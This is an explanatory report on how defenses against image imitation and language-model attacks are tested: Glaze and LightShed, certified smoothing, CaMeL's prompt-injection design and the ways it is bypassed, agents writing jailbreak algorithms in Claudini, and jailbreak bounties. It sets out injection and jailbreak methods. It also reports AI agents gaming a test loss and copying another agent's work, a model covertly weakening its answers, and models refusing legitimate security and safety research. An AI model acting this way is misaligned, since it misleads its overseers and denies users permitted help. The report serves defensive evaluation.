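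A year later, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio, presented a different kind of attack in *LightShed*. They used the public tools to produce protected pictures, trained a model to recognize the changes, and then used it to remove them. The model detected 99.98% of pictures protected by Nightshade and flagged no unprotected ones. Foerster and colleagues also report success against Glaze and several other tools. Two years earlier, Shan had told Keegan (2023), in the interview *Meet Nightshade*, that the developers had looked at quite a few kinds of detector.

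Detection of the protection might suit some artists, because a company that discards every protected picture is no longer training on their work. LightShed can remove the protection, which is worse for them because it makes the pictures useful for training again.

The Glaze team does not appear to have released a new version in response to LightShed. In September 2026, The Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade* page announced Glaze 2.2 as an update for newer graphics cards and described version 2.1 as resistant to "a new attack". The project's description of Glaze lists two known attacks, Noisy Upscaling and an earlier one called IMPRESS, but not LightShed.

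### Whether closed code delayed attackers

Shan and colleagues wrote that several groups had tried to defeat Glaze within three months of its release in March 2023, and that it had withstood the two most serious attempts. Spawning, a company that runs a rival scheme for opting out of AI training, reported in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it seemed to have bypassed Glaze, and shared its findings with the developers.

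IMPRESS followed later in 2023, and its creators gave the Glaze team their code before publication. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected that the IMPRESS study had focused on famous historical artists, whose styles the generator already knew, and had used an unreliable automated score. In the team's own trials, IMPRESS left obvious flaws in imitations of two living artists. These objections shaped the 2024 study, which used human raters and included contemporary artists. Noisy Upscaling scored 43.5% for the contemporary artists and 42.2% for the historical ones.

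Strong public evidence against Glaze therefore took about 15 months to appear, but closed code probably doesn't explain much of the delay. Noisy Upscaling requires no knowledge of Glaze's code and uses tools that already existed when Glaze came out. In the same study, it also defeated Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, whose code was public. Glaze resisted Noisy Upscaling slightly better than those two did, but was less resistant when the forger used no countermeasure. The three tools differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that secrecy helped much.

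LightShed exposed a more basic difficulty, which is that artists need to be able to run Glaze and Nightshade, so attackers can run them too. Attackers can then produce as many protected pictures as they need to train a model that removes the protection. Radiya-Dixit and her coauthors had exploited the same weakness in Fawkes in 2021. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should remain secure even if the enemy has everything but the key. That is hard to achieve here, because the enemy can download the program and the artist has no secret key to change afterward.

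Closed code may have discouraged some less persistent attackers, though nobody has measured how many. It also made good-faith testing harder. Hönig and colleagues could not use Glaze's internal settings to design a stronger attack, so their results may understate its weakness. They could trace the mismatch between versions of Stable Diffusion only because the developers had shared a script. Shan, Wu and colleagues also said that removing Glaze could violate the US ban on circumventing copyright protections, which might deter testers as well as forgers.

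### Who gained from publication

Artists learned from the 2024 study that Glaze was less reliable than its developers' tests had suggested, and could take this into account before posting more work. The developers gained an attack to test against and released a stronger version. The study may also have helped forgers, because Noisy Upscaling was a new combination of familiar tools that people with little technical skill could use. Hönig and colleagues suggest that such people could have bypassed the protections from the start, but they don't document anyone doing so.

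Even a year's notice to the developers could have helped protect only future pictures, because those already copied from the internet would have kept their old protection. Publishing the attack therefore made some existing work easier to imitate, but it also allowed better-informed decisions about new work.

The LightShed team limited the risk of misuse by restricting access to its code. According to the LightShed project page, researchers must request the code by email and may use it only for research. This probably keeps the attack away from many casual forgers, but a company that trains image generators would have the staff to build something similar from the published method.

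### What artists knew about the risk

The Glaze team warned artists that the tool's protection might not last. Shan and colleagues say they did so on the website and download page, on Twitter and in emails. In conference slides, Shan (2023) wrote that before release the team had considered the risks that people could misunderstand Glaze and that it was not future-proof. A year later, he told ABC News that such tools were "far from future-proof" (*Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*).

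These warnings were mostly about future attacks, so an artist reading them would not learn that a forger might already be able to get around Glaze. The 2024 study showed that ordinary fine-tuning weakened version 1.1.1 and that existing tools could remove much of the remaining protection.

The project's website also lists seven things a forger might try, including taking a screenshot, compressing the picture and adding noise, and tells artists, "None of those things break Glaze". Each may well fail by itself, but Noisy Upscaling starts by adding noise, and the same page acknowledges further down that this attack had significant results on version 1.1. An artist who read only the first part could easily become too confident.

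### Imperfect protection and the comparison with antivirus software

The Glaze Project read Hönig and colleagues as arguing that imperfect protection is worse than none and that nobody should release it, and strongly disagreed. It pointed out that people benefit from antivirus software, firewalls and spam filters even though these are also imperfect. It added that artists were losing work every day, while lawsuits and new laws could take years. Shan similarly told Keegan that artists have so little power that any help is valuable.

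In writing, Hönig and colleagues argue more narrowly that tools of this kind cannot *reliably* protect artists, and that a false sense of security may leave some artists worse off than if they had been cautious. They also want developers to provide much stronger evidence before the press promotes a tool.

The comparison with antivirus software is weakest when it comes to updates. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that each year there is a 20% chance that somebody defeats the current version of a tool, and that its developers always release a fix within a month. An antivirus user who installs every update would be exposed for about one month in five years. A picture that a forger downloads today has a

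$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

chance of losing its protection within five years, and no update can restore it. The Glaze Project expects artists to "re-glaze their images as needed", but this does not change copies that other people already have. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes*, a 2026 paper of that title, likewise notes that the defender has only one chance to protect an image.

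Temporary protection can still be useful. More than 81% of the artists in Shan and colleagues' survey said their style had changed during their careers, and half of those were less worried about the theft of old styles. Glaze also lowered the quality of imitations when forgers did nothing to get around it, even in Hönig and colleagues' tests. An artist who mainly worries about hobbyists using standard scripts may find that protection worth a slight loss of picture quality.

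Carlini warns about cautious people who upload pictures only because they trust a protection tool. This may apply to many artists. About half of those surveyed had already cut back on what they posted or expected to, so trust in Glaze 1.1 could have led many of them to post work they would otherwise have held back.

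## Defenses that rest on a proof or on system design

A developer who will not attack their own defense could try to prove that it works. Tests give only a lower bound on vulnerability, but a proof gives an upper bound because it covers every attack the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers have proved such bounds for small changes to images. For prompt injection, they have designed agents that can do only limited damage when an attack succeeds.

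### Certifying an image classifier

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a vote. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the image to change the winner. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning label gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes, and every other label gets at most $p_B$. Then no change smaller than

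$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is its $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$. An attacker could roughly reach that limit by changing 100 pixel values by about 16/255 each, or 1,000 values by about 5/255 each.

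The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works. Moving the image a little moves the cloud of noisy copies a little, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and his coauthors worked out the worst classifier that could have produced the observed votes. With two labels, a change of size $d$ leaves the winner with at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma\big)$$

of the vote. In the example, a change of 0.3 leaves it with at least 75%, and the guaranteed share falls to 50% only at 0.64.

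Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the defender estimates them. Cohen and his coauthors used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. They accepted a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate.

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to classify, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The table compares the 2019 results on ImageNet with those in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee out to the given radius.

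| Radius | Ordinary accuracy, 2019 | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Ordinary accuracy, 2025 | Certified accuracy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 79% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 79% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 68% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 68% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so each could be off by nearly ten percentage points, but the improvement is still large. Hedayatnia and colleagues used an image generator to remove the noise before classification, then trained the classifier on the generator's worst mistakes, which they found with a search much like PGD. The certificate itself needs no attack, but they got these results by using an attacker's method in training.

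The computation required is another obstacle. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, consider even 2,000 model runs per image excessive for many uses. They cut this to 51 by replacing the certificate with a check whose error rate they control, but the guarantee then holds only on average. In their ImageNet test, they capped at 5% the share of future cases in which the check accepts an input whose answer an attacker has flipped. This may suit a system that receives mostly innocent inputs, but the guarantee doesn't hold for any particular image or group of images, so an attacker who can choose the image might look for one where the check fails.

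### Limits of the certificate

The certified radii are small compared with the changes that attackers make in standard tests. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. For an ImageNet photograph 224 pixels wide and high, even 4/255 per value moves it about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. Rotating the picture or covering part of it can move it even further. The classifier might withstand such changes, but the proof doesn't cover them, so the developer still needs adaptive attacks to test it.

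A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a certified answer can still be wrong. An attacker who cannot change the answer may still be able to make the vote so close that the system gives no answer.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a simple classifier that received a certified radius of 1.26 even though a change of about 0.8 altered its answer. Rounding leaves traces in the last digits of a noisy number, and the classifier used them to recognize which number the noise had been added to. It could then easily tell apart inputs whose noisy copies should have overlapped.

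Voráček and Hein extended the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two classes. Their classifier was certified as correct on all of them out to a radius of 3, yet every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could use this to pass an official robustness test if it knew the test images in advance. They found no substantial errors in the certificates of the ordinary classifiers they checked. Their corrected procedure requires almost no extra computation for images, but it came three years after the original proof.

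The noise must also be random. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes how someone who supplies a tampered random number generator can make a classifier's certified robustness wrong by a factor of up to 81. NIST's recommended randomness tests did not detect the tampering. The theorem is still correct after both attacks, which exploit differences between its assumptions and the computer running the defense. People found those differences by looking for ways to cheat the defense.

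### CaMeL and an email to Bob

Most of the prompt-injection defenses that failed in 2025 tried to make a model recognize malicious text or resist it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, instead assumes that a model reading a malicious email may obey it, and limits what the model can then do. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

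1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and keeps track of the fact that the text is untrusted.
3. A separate "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward all the user's messages, nothing happens, because the program has no such step.
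4. The hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter therefore tags the address as derived from the untrusted email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tag against a policy. If the policy allows only trusted recipients and this one is unknown, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

Willison, a software developer, proposed the split between two models in 2023. His design had no tags or policies, so an attacker could redirect the reminder by changing the address. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection that reaches CaMeL's quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable, and the tags exist to control where that value goes.

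CaMeL's developers write, in a passage that Willison quotes, that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved." Users have to write security policies and keep them up to date, and they may get so many approval requests that they start agreeing to everything. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

### What the policies cost

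In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace used in the 2025 retest. They compared it with Randori, their own agent, which has a similar design. Each agent attempted 16 ordinary tasks three times. The table shows the results with GPT-5.2. The totals differ because some of CaMeL's runs under attack did not finish.

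| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

Turning on the policies stopped every attack but nearly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. With a second model, MiMo-v2.5, completions fell from 34 to 18. These figures are imprecise because the test had only 16 different tasks, but a similar system called TypeGuard dropped from 15 of 21 tasks to 8 on AgentDojo's messaging suite when its developers enabled policies. Many useful tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file.

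AgentDojo uses a fixed set of injections, so a score of 0 out of 231 would be weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence here because the design explains why the attacks failed. In about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would include.

Randori avoids much of the loss by letting the planner approve particular uses of untrusted data before it has read any. Both successful attacks on it exploited such an approval. The user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from cannot distinguish a real bill from a forged one in the same file. CaMeL's developers put this kind of attack outside their threat model, which is reasonable, but customers can still lose money this way.

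### Attacks that go around the design

CaMeL's planner can write programs that undermine the system's protection. Garby and colleagues ran one task in which the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, the planner sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose which tool to call.

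They also found mistakes in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's secret account balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter does not tag the variable as depending on the balance. The program can then send an email only if the variable is still "rich", and the email reveals that the customer is rich.

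Information can also leak through a side channel, meaning the system's behavior rather than its output. When a plan fails, CaMeL retries it using ordinary code outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about that secret. One answer is usually harmless, but a program that repeats the process can recover the entire secret bit by bit.

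Garby and colleagues wrote a new interpreter and gave a computer-checked proof that it has no flaws of the first kind. Their retry loop also runs inside the tracked system. For a developer who objects to building attacks, proving the code correct is a real alternative to searching it for leaks. But the proof takes the policies and approvals as given, so it cannot show whether anyone should have let the agent pay from that file. It also allows some information to leak through whether a program finishes.

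*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a formal study from November 2026, identifies a related gap: tags that follow data, but not the choices a program makes based on that data, are not enough to protect every plan. It notes that CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this gap, but does not model that mode.

Connecting secure agents can also produce an insecure system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents without data policies and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both correctly treated the text as untrusted. But the agent in charge pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which handled messaging. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its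 user, followed the planted instruction, and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The researchers fixed this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the fix, though the fix made the agents somewhat less useful. The 0.2% result alone would have given little reason to suspect a flaw in the design. The researchers show that, under a mild assumption, any such chain of agents has this flaw if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

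The separation is harder to maintain when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every likely contingency in advance, which took about 40 branches per plan on average, compared with 4 in AgentDojo. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. It was also vulnerable to an attack they call branch steering. If a plan includes closing any cookie notice, an attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent will follow the approved plan, click the notice and land on a malicious site. Policies give little protection here, because a click on a point on the screen could do almost anything, while a policy on email recipients has a clear meaning.

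CaMeL partly inspired a defense in Google's Chrome browser. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes the defense, a model that can veto an agent's actions and sees only information about each proposed action, not the web page. But Chrome's planning model does read web pages, and Parker calls it "inherently vulnerable" to injection, so Chrome lacks CaMeL's guarantee. Google also runs automated attacks against the system and offers outsiders up to $20,000 for serious breaches.

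### Why nobody can certify harmlessness

CaMeL works because software can recognize a forbidden event, such as sending a file to an unknown address. CaMeL is also designed for trusted users. In a jailbreak, however, the user is the attacker, and the forbidden event is an answer whose harm depends on its meaning.

To prove a limit on how vulnerable a system is, a developer has to define which attacks are allowed and what counts as success. Rando and colleagues argue that certified image defenses were possible because researchers had agreed on both definitions. A rule like "do not help with harmful requests" has neither. Jailbreaks have no natural size limit, because a chatbot should refuse such requests however the user words them. If the model's parameters are public, the attacker can also retrain the model.

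A successful attack is just as hard to define. If a user pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no meaningful weakness. Another user can split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts and assemble the answers. A definition based only on the output would count the first case as a successful attack and could miss the second.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain content whatever the prompt, while an image classifier has to output "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take too many forms for anyone to say precisely what the model must never produce.

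A developer could still use smoothing, which also works for inserted or deleted pieces of text, to prove the narrower claim that a few such edits won't change a filter's decision. That would help against some automated attacks, but the filter's original decision might be wrong, and a person writing a jailbreak can rewrite the whole request. Rando and colleagues encourage work on well-defined problems like this because researchers can measure progress on them. Even after solving one, a chatbot's developer would still need people to try to get harmful answers out of the chatbot.

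## Claudini, attack algorithms written by AI agents

When only a few specialists could break a new defense, a developer who refused to attack it could leave it untested for a long time. AI agents can now do much of the specialists' work. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave agents a collection of published attacks and had them write better ones. The best new attacks beat every published attack in the tests, against both an OpenAI safety filter and MetaSecAlign, which a search attack had already broken in 2025.

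### Agents against image defenses in 2025

A year earlier, agents had struggled to attack image classifiers. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues collected 51 working implementations of published defenses and added 24 from an online course, which were written to be easy to analyze. The agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within a fixed limit. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

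The table combines results from March 2025 with later ones that Carlini and colleagues presented at ICML that July.

| Model running the agent | Course exercises broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research defenses running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. When a defense obfuscated its gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

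### The research loop

Claudini's agents wrote algorithms that search for jailbreaks, rather than writing jailbreaks directly. Each algorithm looks for a short string that makes a model produce a chosen output when added to an input. GCG is the best-known algorithm of this kind. Most such algorithms use the model's gradients, so the attacker needs white-box access.

The agents tried to minimize a loss. If the chosen output has $T$ pieces of text and the model gives the $i$-th piece probability $p_i$, the loss is

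$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i.$$

A loss of zero means that the model is certain to produce the output. The agent repeated four steps:

1. It read the code and results of 33 published attacks, along with its own earlier attempts.
2. It proposed a new variant and wrote the code.
3. It ran the variant with a fixed amount of computing.
4. It examined the loss and used it to plan the next variant.

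The loop ran without human help, although the researchers could step in. They then tested the algorithms on targets the agent had not seen. Every algorithm got the same computing budget, so a new one could not do better just by running longer.

### Results on two defenses

GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an openly released OpenAI model that reads a message and labels it safe or unsafe according to a written policy. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, developed its attacks using a single harmful request. Panfilov and colleagues then tested the attacks on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published attack got 47.5% of these requests past the model, while attacks from two independent runs of the agent got 75% and 80% past it.

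With only 40 requests, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 33% to 63% for the published attack and 65% to 90% for the better of the agent's two attacks. In an earlier abstract, Panfilov and colleagues reported 40% for the agent and at most 10% for published attacks, so the agent's relative advantage is smaller in the revised paper.

This was an adaptive test. The filter outputs only a verdict, so nobody had to generate instructions for a weapon to find out whether an attack worked.

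In the second experiment, the agents developed algorithms to make three small models, unrelated to MetaSecAlign, produce random pieces of text. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, trying to make it print "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. The best algorithm succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best published attack, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%.

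The agents had not worked on MetaSecAlign, but their algorithms used its gradients to build each injection. Printing one word is also a simpler goal than hijacking an office assistant. The researchers fed the injections to the model as numerical codes, some of which may change when converted to text and back. An attacker planting text on a web page might therefore succeed less often.

### Four agents compared

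| Source of the attack | Loss on unseen random targets | Success against MetaSecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 92% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.64 | – |
| Published attack, automatically tuned | 2.45 | 82%* |

\* Best result from any of the tuned published attacks.

The choice of agent matters a great deal. A developer who used GLM-5.1 would have ended up with a weaker attack than if they had tuned an old one, and might have concluded that a fragile defense was robust.

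Agents also need supervision. In one run against the OpenAI filter, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and started gaming the test by lengthening the attack string beyond the limit, searching for lucky random starting points and reusing the previous best string. This greatly reduced the loss on the training request but did not help on new ones. GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut within eight attempts by including the desired output in the starting input. The researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the main comparison. A developer who can't recognize such tricks could misread an agent's results.

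### Taking away the library

To find out how much the agents relied on published work, Panfilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with GCG as the only attack supplied. The agents could still use the internet, though nobody told them to look for other attacks. The percentages in the table convert each loss into the typical probability the model gave to each piece of the desired output.

| Agent | Best loss with all 33 attacks | Best loss with GCG only |
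|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 (89%) | 2.12 (12%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 (35%) | 6.03 (0.2%) |

Opus found another published attack online and downloaded a small model to run it. Even with this reduced start, Opus beat the strongest published attack at its default settings (loss 3.78), but not the tuned version (loss 1.70). GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. It found that a Claude agent was running on the same machines, looked at Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

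The agents' successful algorithms were mostly combinations of published ones with better settings. New ideas were rare and mainly helped when a search had got stuck. Panfilov and colleagues suspect this reflects how they set up the experiment, since an agent had to complete a full attack run before learning anything from it.

The ablation supports one of the main arguments for a defense-only norm, that published attacks help people build new ones. It also suggests that how attacks are published matters. The papers were already online, but agents did much better with working code for 33 attacks and a record of how well each had performed. In 2025, however, Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the paper describing a successful attack on a defense did not significantly help it break that defense. Newer agents may be better at using such material, but the ready-made code probably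 helped too.

Panfilov and colleagues released all their attacks and evaluation code. They argue that the risk is limited because the attacks require white-box access and are not a step change in strength, and that keeping vulnerabilities secret helps only attackers who would find them anyway. Their ablation weakens that last argument, since neither agent came close to its best result without the library.

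None of this gives a developer much reason to avoid a private test, which adds nothing to the library.

### What a test costs now

In 2025, each attempt to break an image defense cost between $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1. Claudini's agents ran on ordinary subscriptions, which cost $200 for Claude Code, $100 for OpenAI's Codex and $20 for OpenCode, used to run Kimi and GLM. Each run also used five A100 graphics processors.

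The final attacks on the OpenAI filter had a budget of $3 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per request. An A100 processor can perform at most about $3 \times 10^{14}$ per second. At a third of that speed, one attack would take about 50 minutes and all 40 would take about 33 hours. If renting the processor costs $2 an hour, the total is about $67. This rough estimate leaves out the agent's experiments, but each had only one three-hundredth of a final attack's budget.

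Lack of money is now a weak excuse for skipping adaptive tests on a model of this size. Lack of expertise is a better one, because somebody has to set up a fair test and notice when an agent games it. Panfilov and colleagues want every new defense to at least withstand attacks written by agents, which is reasonable for a model whose gradients are easy to compute. Both models they attacked were of this kind, so the results do not show how well the agents would handle obfuscated gradients or a defense with several separate parts.

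A company that keeps its model's parameters secret has a particular reason to run these tests, because its white-box access may let it find weaknesses before outside attackers can. If it refuses, it gives up that advantage, while outsiders can still use black-box tools such as AutoDojo, which raised the attack success rate against one filter from 0% to 28% (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). If the company releases the parameters, anyone with a subscription and a few processors can run the tests it refused to run.

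### When commercial models refuse to help

A developer who is willing to test a defense may be unable to get an AI model to help. *Claudini* shows that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 would write attack algorithms in at least one research setting. Other evidence is less encouraging, but most of it concerns ordinary computer security.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes answers too vague to be useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 19.5%. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

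Saying that the work was authorized made refusals more likely. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of those that did not. Removing the statement from the same requests cut refusals from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the gap is not fully explained by students mentioning authorization when asking for riskier things. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. Some distrust is reasonable when a model cannot check the claim. Current models may respond differently.

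The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) is closer to the testing of AI defenses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused simulated AI safety research tasks, while GPT-5 and the older Opus 4.1 refused far fewer. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help with the institute's actual research. It objected to research that involved deception or measured harmful capabilities.

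A developer who gets an open refusal at least knows to try something else. At its release in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 visibly redirected cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model. But for some frontier AI development work, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers complained, the company apologized and made the limits visible. The policy was not aimed at attack research, but hidden limits would be especially harmful there because a developer could mistake a deliberately weakened attack for proof of a strong defense.

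### Vetted access in 2026

AI companies now offer vetted security workers models that refuse fewer requests. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models "block most cyber work" and introduces three levels of access for approved users. OpenAI added two levels to its Daybreak program in August, as Tarre (2026) describes in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*.

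| Level of access | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Organizations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, building attack tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders | Defensive work with general-purpose models |
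| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Vetted defenders | Vulnerability research, checking that exploits work |

OpenAI asks applicants for identification and details of their work on its *Request Daybreak Access* page. In an earlier description of vetted access, it said it would still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. In November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a red-teaming model for finding and patching vulnerabilities. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the model has stricter protections against misuse.

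These programs are for computer security, and Anthropic's descriptions of its three levels do not mention attacks on AI models' defenses. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. Approved users may still have some requests refused. They must also let Anthropic retain their data unless they have an exemption, which could deter a company from using the program to test an unreleased defense.

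Independent researchers have fewer options. As an individual, someone like Munirathinam, who attacked his own injection detectors, could apply only for Defense Access, which does not list building attack tools among its uses. He could try another company's model instead, and so could an attacker whom Anthropic turned away, since Kimi K2.6 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claudini tests.

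## Attacks by outsiders: Anthropic's classifiers and FAR.AI's leaderboard

Vetted access helps developers who want to attack their own defenses. Those who don't can pay outsiders to do it, or wait for outsiders to do it unprompted. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a set of filters before it installed them on Claude. In 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI and a US government agency each attacked the leading companies' products independently.

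### Filters trained on written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen users' messages and a chatbot's answers for material that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may help with. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group in the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Anthropic used the rules to generate sample texts in various languages and styles, then trained the classifiers on them.

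In an automated test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, the filters cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so about 440 still worked. The filters also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and needed 23.7% more computing power, The Decoder reported. A service that receives a million harmless requests a day would refuse about 3,800 more of them.

### 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak

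Anthropic had already invited independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype of the filters, which guarded the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The jailbreakers received ten forbidden questions and could use any technique. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none of them found one.

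Willison, the software developer who wrote about CaMeL, was disappointed by this definition of success because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. Whether he is right depends on the attacker. Making a weapon usually takes many steps. Someone who needs help with all of them needs a jailbreak that keeps working, but a trained chemist stuck on one step may need only one answer.

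A simple model shows what 3,000 hours of failure can prove. Suppose participants discover universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is

$$e^{-3000\lambda},$$

which is about 5% when $\lambda$ is one per 1,000 hours. The bounty is therefore good evidence that universal jailbreaks took these attackers more than 1,000 hours each to find, on average. Ten people working full-time would put in 1,000 hours in less than three weeks. An hour of an expert's time is also worth more than an hour of a beginner's, and the total does not distinguish them.

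A full $15,000 prize would have come to only about $5 per hour of the participants' combined work. Many people enjoy this kind of challenge, but a professional who needs the income would have had better options, and a criminal or a hostile government might value a working jailbreak much more highly.

### The filters fall within a week

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a newer version of the filters in a public demonstration with eight questions. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages. The filters held for five days. By the end, four people had got past the filters on all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one had found a true universal jailbreak. The successful techniques included ciphers and role-play.

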